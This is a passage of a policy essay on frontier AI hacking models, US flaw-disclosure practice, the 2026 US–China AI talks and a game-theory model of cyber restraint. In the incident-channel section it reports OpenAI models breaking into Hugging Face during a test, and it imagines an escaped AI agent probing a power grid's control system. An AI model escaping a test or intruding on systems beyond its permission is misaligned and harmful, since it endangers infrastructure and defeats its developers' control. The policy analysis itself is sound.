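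The NSA is a natural choice for this work because few other agencies have the skills. But it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and its director, General Rudd, also heads Cyber Command. If the NSA's testers learn that a new model can break into a common type of router, the discovery is useful for both defense and offense. VandeHei describes only tests, so his account does not show that the NSA has used the results to attack anyone. When Rudd described Cyber Command's AI pilot projects to senators, he did not name the models.

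### How allies and China reacted

The June order cut off businesses and government users in US-allied countries from Anthropic's best models overnight and without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski, two British academics, argue that access to such models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that an ally can now lose it within days. They admit that the danger lies mostly in the future, since most intruders still get in through basic security failings.

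Few countries could build replacements. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced models, and the cost of building one at least doubles every year. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that other governments negotiate guaranteed access, pool their resources and run downloadable models on their own machines. But the best downloadable models are mostly Chinese, so an order meant partly to keep American technology from China may push America's friends towards Chinese products. Asia Society makes the same point.

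The Mythos announcement also revived interest in US–China talks on AI risk. China's complaint at the UN about private firms and small circles of countries fairly describes Glasswing. But Chinese developers were not far behind. Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, puts Kimi K3 roughly level with the best American models of six months earlier. He suspects that neither government will want everyone to have such models once they get really good, and he expects China to restrict them because hacking with Chinese models could embarrass the Communist Party.

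### Fix the flaw or keep it

A government that learns of an unknown software flaw can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for its own use. Suppose the NSA finds one in an operating system used by both a US electricity company and a foreign defence ministry. If the agency tells the maker, the maker can release an update, and everyone who installs it is protected from attacks that use the flaw, including the ministry. If the agency keeps quiet, it can read the ministry's files, but the electricity company stays exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

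The United States decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. Officials from spy agencies, the military and civilian departments weigh how widely the software is used, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. Britain published a similar procedure in 2018. Both governments say they usually prefer to disclose. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but the rest may have been the most valuable ones. The figure also does not show how long the agency used a flaw before reporting it.

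Since 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with the Ministry of State Security, so Chinese spies may learn of a flaw before the maker has fixed it.

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find it. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, estimated that outsiders discover about 6% of a typical stock of zero-days within a year. A Harvard study published the same year, using different data, estimated 15 to 20%. AI probably raises the rate, because a spy agency and a criminal gang that ask similar models to search the same program will often find the same flaws. That weakens the case for keeping them secret.

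A government whose model is well ahead of everyone else's can find software flaws that its rivals cannot. American intelligence officials call this advantage NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Limits on who may use the best models therefore make it safer for that government to keep flaws secret, whatever the reason for the limits.

### EternalBlue

The NSA once kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it thought nobody else could use. The flaw was in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The NSA's exploit for it, EternalBlue, let an intruder take over a machine without a password and without anyone clicking on a link. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and that the intelligence it produced was exceptional.

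The agency then lost control of its tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members nobody has publicly identified, began publishing them in 2016. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue.

On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a ransomware program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, estimated that worldwide losses could reach $4 billion. The ransoms brought in only about $140,000. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

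NotPetya followed on 27 June and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide, including losses of about $870 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at the delivery company FedEx and up to $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The program also spread with stolen passwords, even to computers that had the fix, so nobody can say how much of the damage EternalBlue caused.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of missiles from the American military. The victims share some of the blame, because they had not installed a fix that was available two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya. But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, most of their computers would probably have been safe by 2017. The agency would also have lost five years of intelligence, whose value only it can judge.

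In both attacks, the governments that investigated blamed other states, not criminals. The United States had kept the flaw secret to gain an advantage over its rivals, and two of those rivals later used it. A leaked exploit works against one flaw until people install the fix, but a stolen copy of a model like Mythos could keep finding new flaws.

### The cryptography request

The choice came up again in December 2026, over flaws in the mathematics behind encryption. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of America's national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The NSA and two other agencies wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption now in use (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

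The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Only a small team coordinating closely with the agency would do any further work (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request from the administration, though it was unclear whether every company had complied, and said intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. Reuters reported only that the agency was still considering limits (cited in Abdullahi, 2026, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research*). On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

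The companies confirmed the discoveries but not the request. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected encryption, and Johnson (2026) describes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* how this allowed alarming rumours to circulate.

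Both companies opposed slowing the research and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes being careful about publishing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. She welcomes coordination with security agencies over flaws in systems already in use, to allow time for fixes. But cryptographers trust a method because it has survived decades of open attack, and she argues that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of companies. If American researchers stop, their rivals may find the same weaknesses while defenders know less.

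She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the facts of the case support her. If two companies separately found such weaknesses within months, a third could too. A pause would be easier to defend as a way to gain time, since replacing encryption across the internet will take years. It would also leave less for a foreign spy to steal. This case for a pause holds only if foreign researchers are well behind, which the public cannot check.

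The American government has partly chosen to fix these weaknesses, because it told everyone to change their encryption and China can read that advice too. Keeping the details secret also protects people who have not yet switched. But new encryption doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. If the weaknesses ever become practical to exploit, agencies with large stores of intercepted messages, very likely including the NSA, could read some of the old ones. A small team that reported to the NSA would also let the agency learn about the next discovery early.

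### Protection from criminals or a national lead

These limits could protect everyone from criminals. For two months, Glasswing's partners could fix their software while gangs had no model as good, and many of the fixes reached people in every country, including China. The government also soon let foreigners use Fable 5, the version with safeguards.

The limits could also preserve an American lead. Chinese organisations had no access to Mythos, and by July the government was keeping Mythos 5 even from its allies. The agency that helps to judge the models also runs hacking operations, and the administration's March cyber strategy promised to use such operations. So far the same limits have served both aims, so officials have not had to choose between them.

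Tracking what American agencies do with the flaws they find using these models could help separate the two explanations. If the aim is protection, the agencies should report nearly all of the flaws to the software's makers within weeks, including those in Chinese products. The government could publish the number of flaws found, the share reported and the average delay without identifying any individual flaw. If it kept many more flaws secret than before, or kept them secret for longer, it would be using the models to build a stockpile.

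The US government's treatment of foreign defenders is easier to observe. A policy aimed only at criminals would let a vetted hospital in Germany use the strongest model under supervision. It would also offer Chinese hospitals and power companies some help, perhaps by searching their software for vulnerabilities and passing on the results. The US government has a legitimate reason to hesitate over China, but not Germany, because the Chinese state could make a company hand over what it learned.

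Downloadable models will provide another test of whether fear of criminals explains the American limits on Mythos Preview. If these models stay six months behind the best American ones, one should have matched Mythos by about October 2026. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimates, a match may not come until about May 2027. Criminals could then download a model with the same abilities, whether or not access to Mythos was limited. If the United States still refused to let allied power companies use Mythos, fear of criminals could hardly be the reason.

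## The US–China AI talks of 2026

American limits on Mythos do not restrict a Chinese hacking model that anyone can download, and Chinese limits would not apply to American models. This gave the two governments a reason to talk about AI in 2026. They agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, but neither has publicly offered to limit its own hacking.

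### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments had held AI talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024, and mostly discussed military uses. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in President Biden's White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first showed no interest, partly because it resented American export controls. It agreed to talk after deciding that doing so carried little risk.

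Six months after the meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. They held no more formal talks on AI risks for two years.

MacCarthy and Schonander say the Geneva discussion drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society, however, says White House and State Department generalists led the American team. It argues that the channel lapsed after the 2024 election because no institution with both technical skill and authority was running it.

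Gewirtz's simpler explanation is that the new administration did not want the talks. Its senior officials, including Vice President JD Vance, openly mocked AI safety. Gewirtz served under the other party, but his account best explains the timing, because no delegation, however well chosen, can meet unless its government is willing to send it. Who attends matters more now that both governments say they want to talk.

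### Beijing, May 2026

Gewirtz thought Mythos had changed minds in the Trump administration. Before the Beijing summit, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, guessed that the Americans were the ones pushing the subject.

On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" of good practice to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors. He later ranked the planned AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements. But the White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, rare earths, beef and poultry, and does not mention AI or hacking.

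China's Foreign Ministry officially announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to start a dialogue, but gave no details of what the dialogue would cover, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The Americans did give the talks a purpose, but in interviews. Neither government addressed its own cyber operations in its announcement.

Bessent told CNBC that there would be no such talks if China were ahead in AI, and that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the protocol and then take it to the world, Lawder reported. On the same day, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai published an essay ruling out China's "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. Cai does not speak for the Chinese government, but few governments would accept the role Bessent described.

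Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that eight weeks later the governments had announced few details.

### Washington, September 2026

Trade negotiators took the next step the weekend before Xi's state visit, when Bessent worked on an incident channel in talks with Chinese officials, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). When the visit ended on 25 September, both governments published short, nearly identical passages on AI.

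The White House wrote that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and would set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this beside the Chinese version. The official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" for both the dialogue and the incidents and puts the next exchange "in November 2026".

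"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government was still writing "AI" the next day. Although the name itself hardly matters, this discrepancy is a good reason to be careful with agreements that only one side reports.

Neither passage mentions non-state actors, the purpose Bessent had given in May, or what the two governments do to each other's networks. The rest of the Chinese list covers tariffs, drug enforcement and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo, but not hacking. A month earlier, the US Justice Department had accused a company in China of running hacking platforms for Chinese spies and soldiers.

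The two militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit fell short of major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. A few hours before the White House published its text, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That description was still fair after the text came out, because the governments had agreed only to hold talks and set up another communication channel.

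China's Foreign Ministry sounded willing but vague in the following weeks. On 28 September its spokesman Guo Jiakun said, according to Xinhua's Japanese service, that China was ready to continue exchanges through the dialogue and that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. On 8 October a reporter asked another ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking "the competent authorities", according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, and did not say who they were. This may have been an ordinary evasion, but it also fits Asia Society's complaint that China has no clearly empowered body to judge the risks of the most advanced models.

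### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' next meeting would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks had not yet taken place.

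Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC about a more specific understanding, under which a person must take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and AI must not act on its own in "major military actions" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

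It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November, as the Chinese text had said it would. Bessent and Trump described a conversation between the presidents, and neither is reported to have mentioned a separate meeting of officials. This conversation may have been the planned dialogue. Its known subjects were superintelligence, guardrails and military decisions.

The reports of both understandings come from interviews with Americans. Until China's government confirms them in similar words, they are weaker evidence of agreement than the matching texts from September.

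Bessent also left the scope unclear. "Any military decisions" would cover almost everything an army does with AI, while "major military actions" might cover very little, and he did not say whether either phrase includes hacking. Using an AI agent to black out a city would probably count as a major military action, but using one to plant hidden logins at a hundred power companies might not. If a civilian intelligence agency such as China's Ministry of State Security ran the operation, it might not be military at all.

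Human involvement is also an easy condition to meet. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 would have complied, because people approved the break-ins, even though they left most of the work to Claude. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was clearer because it covered a single decision that very few people can make. A cyber operation consists of thousands of small decisions, and the attackers choose which ones a person reviews.

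Neither government let the talks slow the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In the interview about the military understanding, Bessent also said an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

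### Why criminals and terrorists came first

A promise to deny criminals access to hacking models doesn't restrict either government's own hackers, who already have such models. It also doesn't require either government to admit to its own operations. Bessent could discuss ransomware gangs without mentioning the National Security Agency, and his Chinese counterparts could do so without mentioning Volt Typhoon.

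China has its own reasons to worry about such gangs. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, pointed out that if Chinese developers are nine months behind, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos will appear after much of the world has repaired its software. Chinese water plants could then be among the easiest targets left. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing listed the spread of attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing cross-border risks.

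Sheehan wondered whether Beijing shares the American fear. He suggested, in what he called a "half-baked take", that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists than the United States does, and feels besieged mostly by the United States. Gewirtz and Schneider disagreed. Gewirtz said he could think of no regime that plans for the worst case as intensely as China's, and Schneider mentioned claims that fear of foreign extremists helped start the crackdown in Xinjiang.

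The official record partly supports Sheehan. Only the American side described non-state actors as the purpose of the talks, and both governments left them out in September. But China may just have wanted a broader agenda. Before the Beijing summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which could apply to almost any danger from AI.

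Even this subject becomes difficult once it gets specific. The most effective step against criminals might be to stop publishing the weights of the best hacking models. Chinese companies publish almost all of theirs because they want customers around the world to build on them. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to stop as an attempt to hold back its industry. The United States is also badly placed to apply that pressure, because the Trump administration praised the "geostrategic value" of American open models in its 2025 AI plan. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the two sides discuss how to make such models safer, but not whether to release them.

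The talks may also be useful for spying. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, argued in July that the dialogue would give the United States a view of China's progress, successes and failures. Without it, she said, Americans would lose a way to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (quoted by Chow). Chu no longer works for the government, but a Chinese official who read this would have good reason to disclose as little as possible.

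### What an incident channel could do

Suppose engineers at our electricity company find an AI agent in the control system, testing which circuit breakers respond. Its commands come from servers in China. A ransomware gang may have rented the servers, a Chinese military unit may be operating the agent, or a Chinese company may have lost control of it during a test, as OpenAI did in July when its models broke into Hugging Face. Xiao warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunction like this for a deliberate attack. An American official then uses the new channel to ask what is going on.

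The channel would work best if the agent had escaped from a test. Its developer could find it in the company's records and shut it down, and Chinese officials could send instructions for removing whatever it left behind. Everyone involved would want this to succeed. Ideally, Chinese officials would send a warning before the engineers noticed anything, but that would require the developer to have told its own government promptly.

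If a gang was responsible, Chinese police could have the servers switched off within hours, whereas a formal request for legal help would take far longer. But the police would have to be willing to act, and the gang might move to servers in another country.

If the Chinese state was responsible, its officials would presumably deny it in the same words an innocent government would use. They might blame a malfunction. The official on the line might not know the truth, because intelligence agencies rarely tell diplomats about their operations. Asia Society doubts that the NSA belongs in the first stages of the dialogue. But the NSA and its Chinese counterparts are the most likely to know whether an intrusion is their own, so officials using a channel without access to them would often truthfully answer that they don't know.

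The Americans would therefore learn more from what the agent did next than from the reply. If the agent stopped within minutes and stayed away, the engineers would be safer whoever had sent it, and nobody in Washington would have to decide that night whether the country was under attack. A government that had ordered the operation could also back out without admitting anything. But governments would be more willing to run risky operations if they could call each failure an accident. A government could not do this often, because nobody would believe its third claim of a malfunction in another country's power grid.

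The governments have not published any rules for the channel. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, and EconoTimes noted that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A hidden login that a person installed by hand is presumably not an AI incident, so most of what Volt Typhoon is accused of would fall outside the channel. The planned memorandum between the militaries might cover the discovery of such a login.

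Similar arrangements have had discouraging results. The United States and China agreed on a hotline for cybercrime in 2015 but continued to accuse each other. Russia complained at the UN this July that its accusers had never used the directory of contacts set up for such cases. Sheehan said he had very low expectations of a hotline that each side would call as soon as something went wrong. Still, a hotline requires few resources, and the owner of an escaped AI agent may be eager to report its intrusions, which is not true of other kinds of intrusion.

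### Exchange technical knowledge, and bargain over nothing

Outside experts disagree about how much the dialogue should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander make the least ambitious proposal, which is for government specialists to meet regularly on a short list of technical problems, such as hacking, weapons of mass destruction and AI errors that could damage infrastructure. The specialists would compare how they test models and reduce the dangers. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and limits on open models would stay off the agenda.

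Their best argument is that nobody can cheat on an exchange of information the way a government can cheat on a promise. The meetings could survive a trade dispute or a hacking scandal because neither side would have made a concession it might want to take back. They would also let officials who may need each other in an emergency meet beforehand.

But the exchange would cover AI-enabled hacking, the subject that started the talks, in the least depth. The US government keeps its test of models' hacking ability secret and is unlikely to explain it to Chinese officials. Asia Society thinks biological, radiological and nuclear dangers might be easier to start with, since Chinese hacking of American infrastructure makes cyberattacks a particularly sensitive subject. Even a very good exchange would not restrict either country's hacking.

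Sheehan's approach is similar, and MacCarthy and Schonander borrow his idea of "parallel" action, in which each government improves its own testing for its own reasons, without waiting for the other. Sheehan pays more attention to conditions inside China. He says Chinese AI companies must satisfy many government rules but do far less voluntary testing for the most serious dangers than American companies do. Better Chinese tests would protect Americans too, because a gang in one country can use a model to attack another country.

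The main objection, which Sheehan himself raises, is that someone who learns how to test a model for a dangerous ability may also learn how to build it. He thinks the two sides could share fairly general information without much risk, though he acknowledges that testing specialists disagree about this. Parallel action also works only where each government already wants to act, as with making its own models hard for criminals to misuse. It would not get either government out of the other's networks, because neither wants to leave while its rival stays.

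### Agree on red lines

The analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, goes further and proposes a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments define red lines, meaning acts that neither will tolerate. These would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biological dangers, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models and their use by non-state actors.

This would deal with the biggest weakness of the incident channel. If the governments had agreed in advance that an AI agent in a power company's control system crosses a line, an official who received a warning about one would know how serious it was. Some Chinese scholars seem open to such a discussion. Cai's list of suitable subjects includes cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University called mutually acceptable red lines essential, though he was writing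 about AI in nuclear command systems.

MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the next round of talks cannot achieve this, and that the two sides first need to rebuild a minimum of trust. They make the same objection to Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who hopes for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. They are probably right about the timing, but waiting for trust could postpone the subject forever, because hidden access to power grids is one of the main reasons trust is so low.

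A red line on "AI-enabled" operations might also be far too broad. State hackers already use AI to write code, translate stolen documents and study software flaws, so before long the phrase could describe nearly every operation either country runs.

### Ban autonomous attacks on infrastructure

A narrower proposal avoids that problem. "Cyberwar's New Frontier", published in Foreign Affairs in April 2026, proposed a ban on autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure. Under such a ban, a government could not let an AI agent decide by itself to disrupt a power grid or a hospital.

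Governments would give up little by accepting this ban, which makes it easier to negotiate. Neither side's commanders want a machine to start a war by mistake. Dubber and Lazar knew of no such agent in use in 2025, and governments give up weapons more readily before they depend on them. The ban would also extend a principle that the presidents endorsed for nuclear weapons in 2024 and, if Bessent's account is right, for major military actions in November.

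The main objection is that outsiders can rarely tell how much an agent did by itself. After the July attack on Taiwan's government, even people in Taiwan disagreed about whether it had been fully automated. An accused state could always say that an officer had approved the operation, and having an officer spend a few minutes approving it might make the claim true.

The ban also would not stop a blackout that a person ordered, or an agent that only gained access and waited. It would not make our electricity company any safer from a deliberate attack, but it would be worth having as protection against accidents, particularly if agents become as common in military hacking as they are in crime.

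### Get the hackers out

Elizabeth Vish of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, made the most demanding proposal on the day the Beijing summit opened. In *Cyber Redlines and China* (2026), she argues that the United States should stop tolerating Chinese access, "regardless of intent," to systems that have no value for espionage and could be useful only for harming civilians.

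Her proposal is the only one of these aimed directly at pre-positioning, which she convincingly compares to physical sabotage. The United States would not accept Chinese soldiers preparing to blow up its power stations, so she asks why it should accept military hackers doing the same job. Under her proposal, investigators would still have to identify an intruder, but they would not have to show what the intruder intended.

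Vish does not expect China to leave just because it is asked to. She wants the United States and its allies to impose penalties that are public, proportionate and easy to apply and lift. Her examples are stricter enforcement of the 2022 law against imports made with Uyghur forced labour, and more seizures of sanctioned oil on its way to China. The first is an awkward choice, because relaxing the law whenever Chinese hackers behaved well would undermine its purpose of combating forced labour.

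A bigger difficulty is that such threats compete with a government's other goals. In Vish's own example, Biden warned Russia in 2021 of consequences if it went on sheltering ransomware gangs, but by early 2022 his administration needed its sanctions and other pressure to oppose the invasion of Ukraine. Ransomware attacks on American infrastructure had surged again by 2023. The same could easily happen with China. The Trump administration reportedly shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon in 2025 to protect a trade truce, and in Shenzhen the presidents agreed to extend that truce beyond January.

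Vish's red line also applies only to China. She does not say whether American hackers should withdraw from the networks of Chinese power stations, if they are in any. The day after she published her article, Trump told reporters that "we're doing things to them". Chinese officials would surely ask for the same rule in return. A mutual rule would be fairer and would need fewer threats, but it would also bind American commanders.

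## Why states exempt themselves: the explanations tested

A mutual ban on breaking into the control systems of civilian power grids would make American and Chinese households safer, yet neither government has publicly offered one. Scholars have given several reasons for this. Hacking may be too valuable to give up, a promise to stop may be impossible to verify, or each government may fear that it alone would keep the promise. A simple model helps distinguish these reasons.

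### Two states and two decisions

Two states must each decide whether to police the criminal hackers on their own territory and whether to hack the other. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

When a state polices its gangs, it loses 1 and each state gains 2, because the gangs attack both. Policing leaves a state better off by 1, whatever the other does, so both states police their gangs and each ends up with 3.

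Hacking gives the hacker a gain, g, of 3 and costs the victim, c, of 4.

| | B holds back | B hacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B +3 |
| **A hacks** | A +3, B −4 | A −1, B −1 |

Hacking leaves A better off by 3 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both hack and each ends at −1, although each would have had 0 if neither had. This is a prisoners' dilemma. In his sceptical 2011 essay *Cybersecurity Treaties*, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith wrote that agreements on state hacking would be attempts to solve some form of it.

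States deal with each other year after year, so each can make its future restraint depend on the other's restraint now. Suppose two states agree not to hack each other, and a detected breach ends the agreement for good. A state that cheats gains g at once. If the other state catches it, both resume hacking, and the cheating state loses c − g in every later round.

Later losses count for less than immediate ones, and the discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much less. At d = 0.9, a loss of 1 in the next round counts as 0.9 today, a loss of 1 in the round after that as 0.81, and so on. The future losses add up to d(c − g)/(1 − d), which is 9 with these numbers.

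If p is the chance per round that the other state detects a breach, cheating does not pay as long as

g ≤ p × d(c − g)/(1 − d)

which rearranges to

p ≥ g(1 − d)/(d(c − g)).

Here the threshold is 3/9, or one in three. A state that plans to cheat in every round until someone catches it faces the same threshold.

AI could raise or lower the chance of detection needed to sustain the deal. If it raises the harm c to 6, the future losses grow to 27, and a detection chance of one in nine is enough. If it raises the gain g to 3.5 while c stays at 4, the future losses shrink to 4.5, and the required chance rises to about 78%. If gain and harm grow in the same proportion, the required chance stays the same. If states are too impatient, with d below g/c (0.75 in the first example), even certain detection would not sustain the deal.

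The model treats spying and blackouts as one activity, includes only two identical states, and assumes that the victim really will end the deal after a breach. It also leaves out mistakes. If there were a 5% chance in each round that a false accusation ends the deal, two honest states would keep it for only 20 rounds on average. To deter breaches, the chance that a real breach ends the deal would then have to be about 53%, partly because a state risks less by breaking a deal that may collapse anyway.

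The model also overstates how readily governments would police gangs, because it assumes that no government benefits from the gangs on its territory. If a gang is worth 2 to the government that shelters it, the government loses 3 in all by shutting it down and gains only 2, so it leaves the gang alone. Russia's treatment of ransomware gangs looks closer to this case.

### Too useful to give up

The simplest explanation for the exemptions is that g is large. Goldsmith thought the American government would never give up the NSA's tools for getting into foreign systems. He believed that China was hiding code in American infrastructure to make up for its weaker conventional forces, and that Iran or North Korea might want to be able to shut down the American grid even if this left their own grids more exposed. Dubber and Lazar add a reason why small powers might want AI agents in particular. An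 agent could serve as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates by itself after an enemy has destroyed the government, giving states that cannot afford nuclear weapons a deterrent.

Goldsmith's more original point is that states would gain differently from the same treaty. He was criticising a treaty that Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake had proposed in 2010. It would have banned cyberattacks on civilian targets but allowed spying and attacks on military ones. Goldsmith objected that this suited the United States but offered China little. The United States depends heavily on vulnerable civilian networks and is very good at spying, while China's civilian networks were thought to be safer and its army relied on them less.

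In the model, if one of the two states loses only 2.5 when it is hacked, it has a net gain of 0.5 in every round when both hack. Both states would like a safer grid, but this state would prefer even more that the other's grid stay unsafe. It is therefore better off without a deal, however good detection becomes.

The failure of the 2015 infrastructure pledge fits this explanation, since American officials worried about losing the code they had hidden in foreign networks. China's promise that year to stop stealing trade secrets does not fit, because the thefts were valuable to China. The United States offered in return only to give up something it was already known not to do, and Goldsmith had argued that such offers win no concessions. The threat of sanctions seems to have persuaded China instead. An operation's usefulness therefore makes states less willing to restrain themselves but doesn't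 rule out restraint. Usefulness also fails to explain why Russian hackers keep attacking power systems when, by Lennart Maschmeyer's account, their attacks on Ukraine achieved so little.

### No way to check

In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018), Borghard and Lonergan, then research fellows at the US Army's academy at West Point, listed four obstacles to such agreements: states cannot measure each other's strength, cannot predict what new techniques will do, cannot monitor compliance and would struggle to punish a breach. They noted that inspectors can count warheads, but anyone can replace a destroyed hacking tool with another copy. A tool built for one target may also be useless against another.

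Monitoring is the hardest of the four. People can write malware almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and they would learn where those networks were weak. The less intrusive method is for each side to spy on the other. Cold War satellites could photograph missile bases from orbit, but a spy has to break into a defence ministry's computers to see what is on them, and officials who discover the break-in cannot tell whether it is treaty monitoring or the start of an attack.

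Secrecy makes limits on digital weapons hard to verify. In *Look Toward Norms, Not Treaties, to Regulate Digital Weapons*, Król contrasts nuclear weapons, which deter because others can see them, with digital weapons, which work only while they stay hidden. If American officials showed China the flaw they would use against a Chinese power grid, Chinese engineers could fix it. Disclosure could therefore disarm a country one flaw at a time, but disclosing ten flaws would not show whether it held an eleventh. If a treaty let each side keep a few, inspectors could not check compliance without revealing the permitted flaws and making them useless.

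Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023), in *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, interviewed experts about the obstacles to controlling cyber weapons. ESMT Berlin (2024), the business school where Pleil works, summarised the main ones as rapid technical change, missing definitions, the dual use of the tools and a lack of political will. The first three are real difficulties, but "a lack of political will" mostly restates the behaviour that needs explaining.

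The verification argument applies very well to hidden access to power grids. Volt Typhoon spent years inside American networks, which suggests that a state could break a promise to stay out in its first year and benefit long before anyone noticed. A hidden login can also become an attack in seconds. Rebuilding banned missiles, by contrast, usually takes months or years, according to Goldsmith, so rivals have time to react.

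The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons does not fit the explanation that governments reject limits they cannot verify. Biden and Xi endorsed human control over every decision to launch, though nobody outside the two governments can check it. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons goes much further, and it has no inspection system either. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly kept a huge programme. Verification matters a great deal to whether a ban works, but governments will agree to a ban without it when they don't much want the weapon, or when they plan to cheat.

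Identifying the attacker also isn't enough to deter states. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven operations that governments or investigators had attributed to states. Attribution was comparatively strong in all of them, but there were almost no legal consequences or compensation. In the model, detection deters only if the victim acts on it, and in these cases the victims mostly didn't. The study could only include operations that someone had already traced, so it doesn't show how often states go unnoticed.

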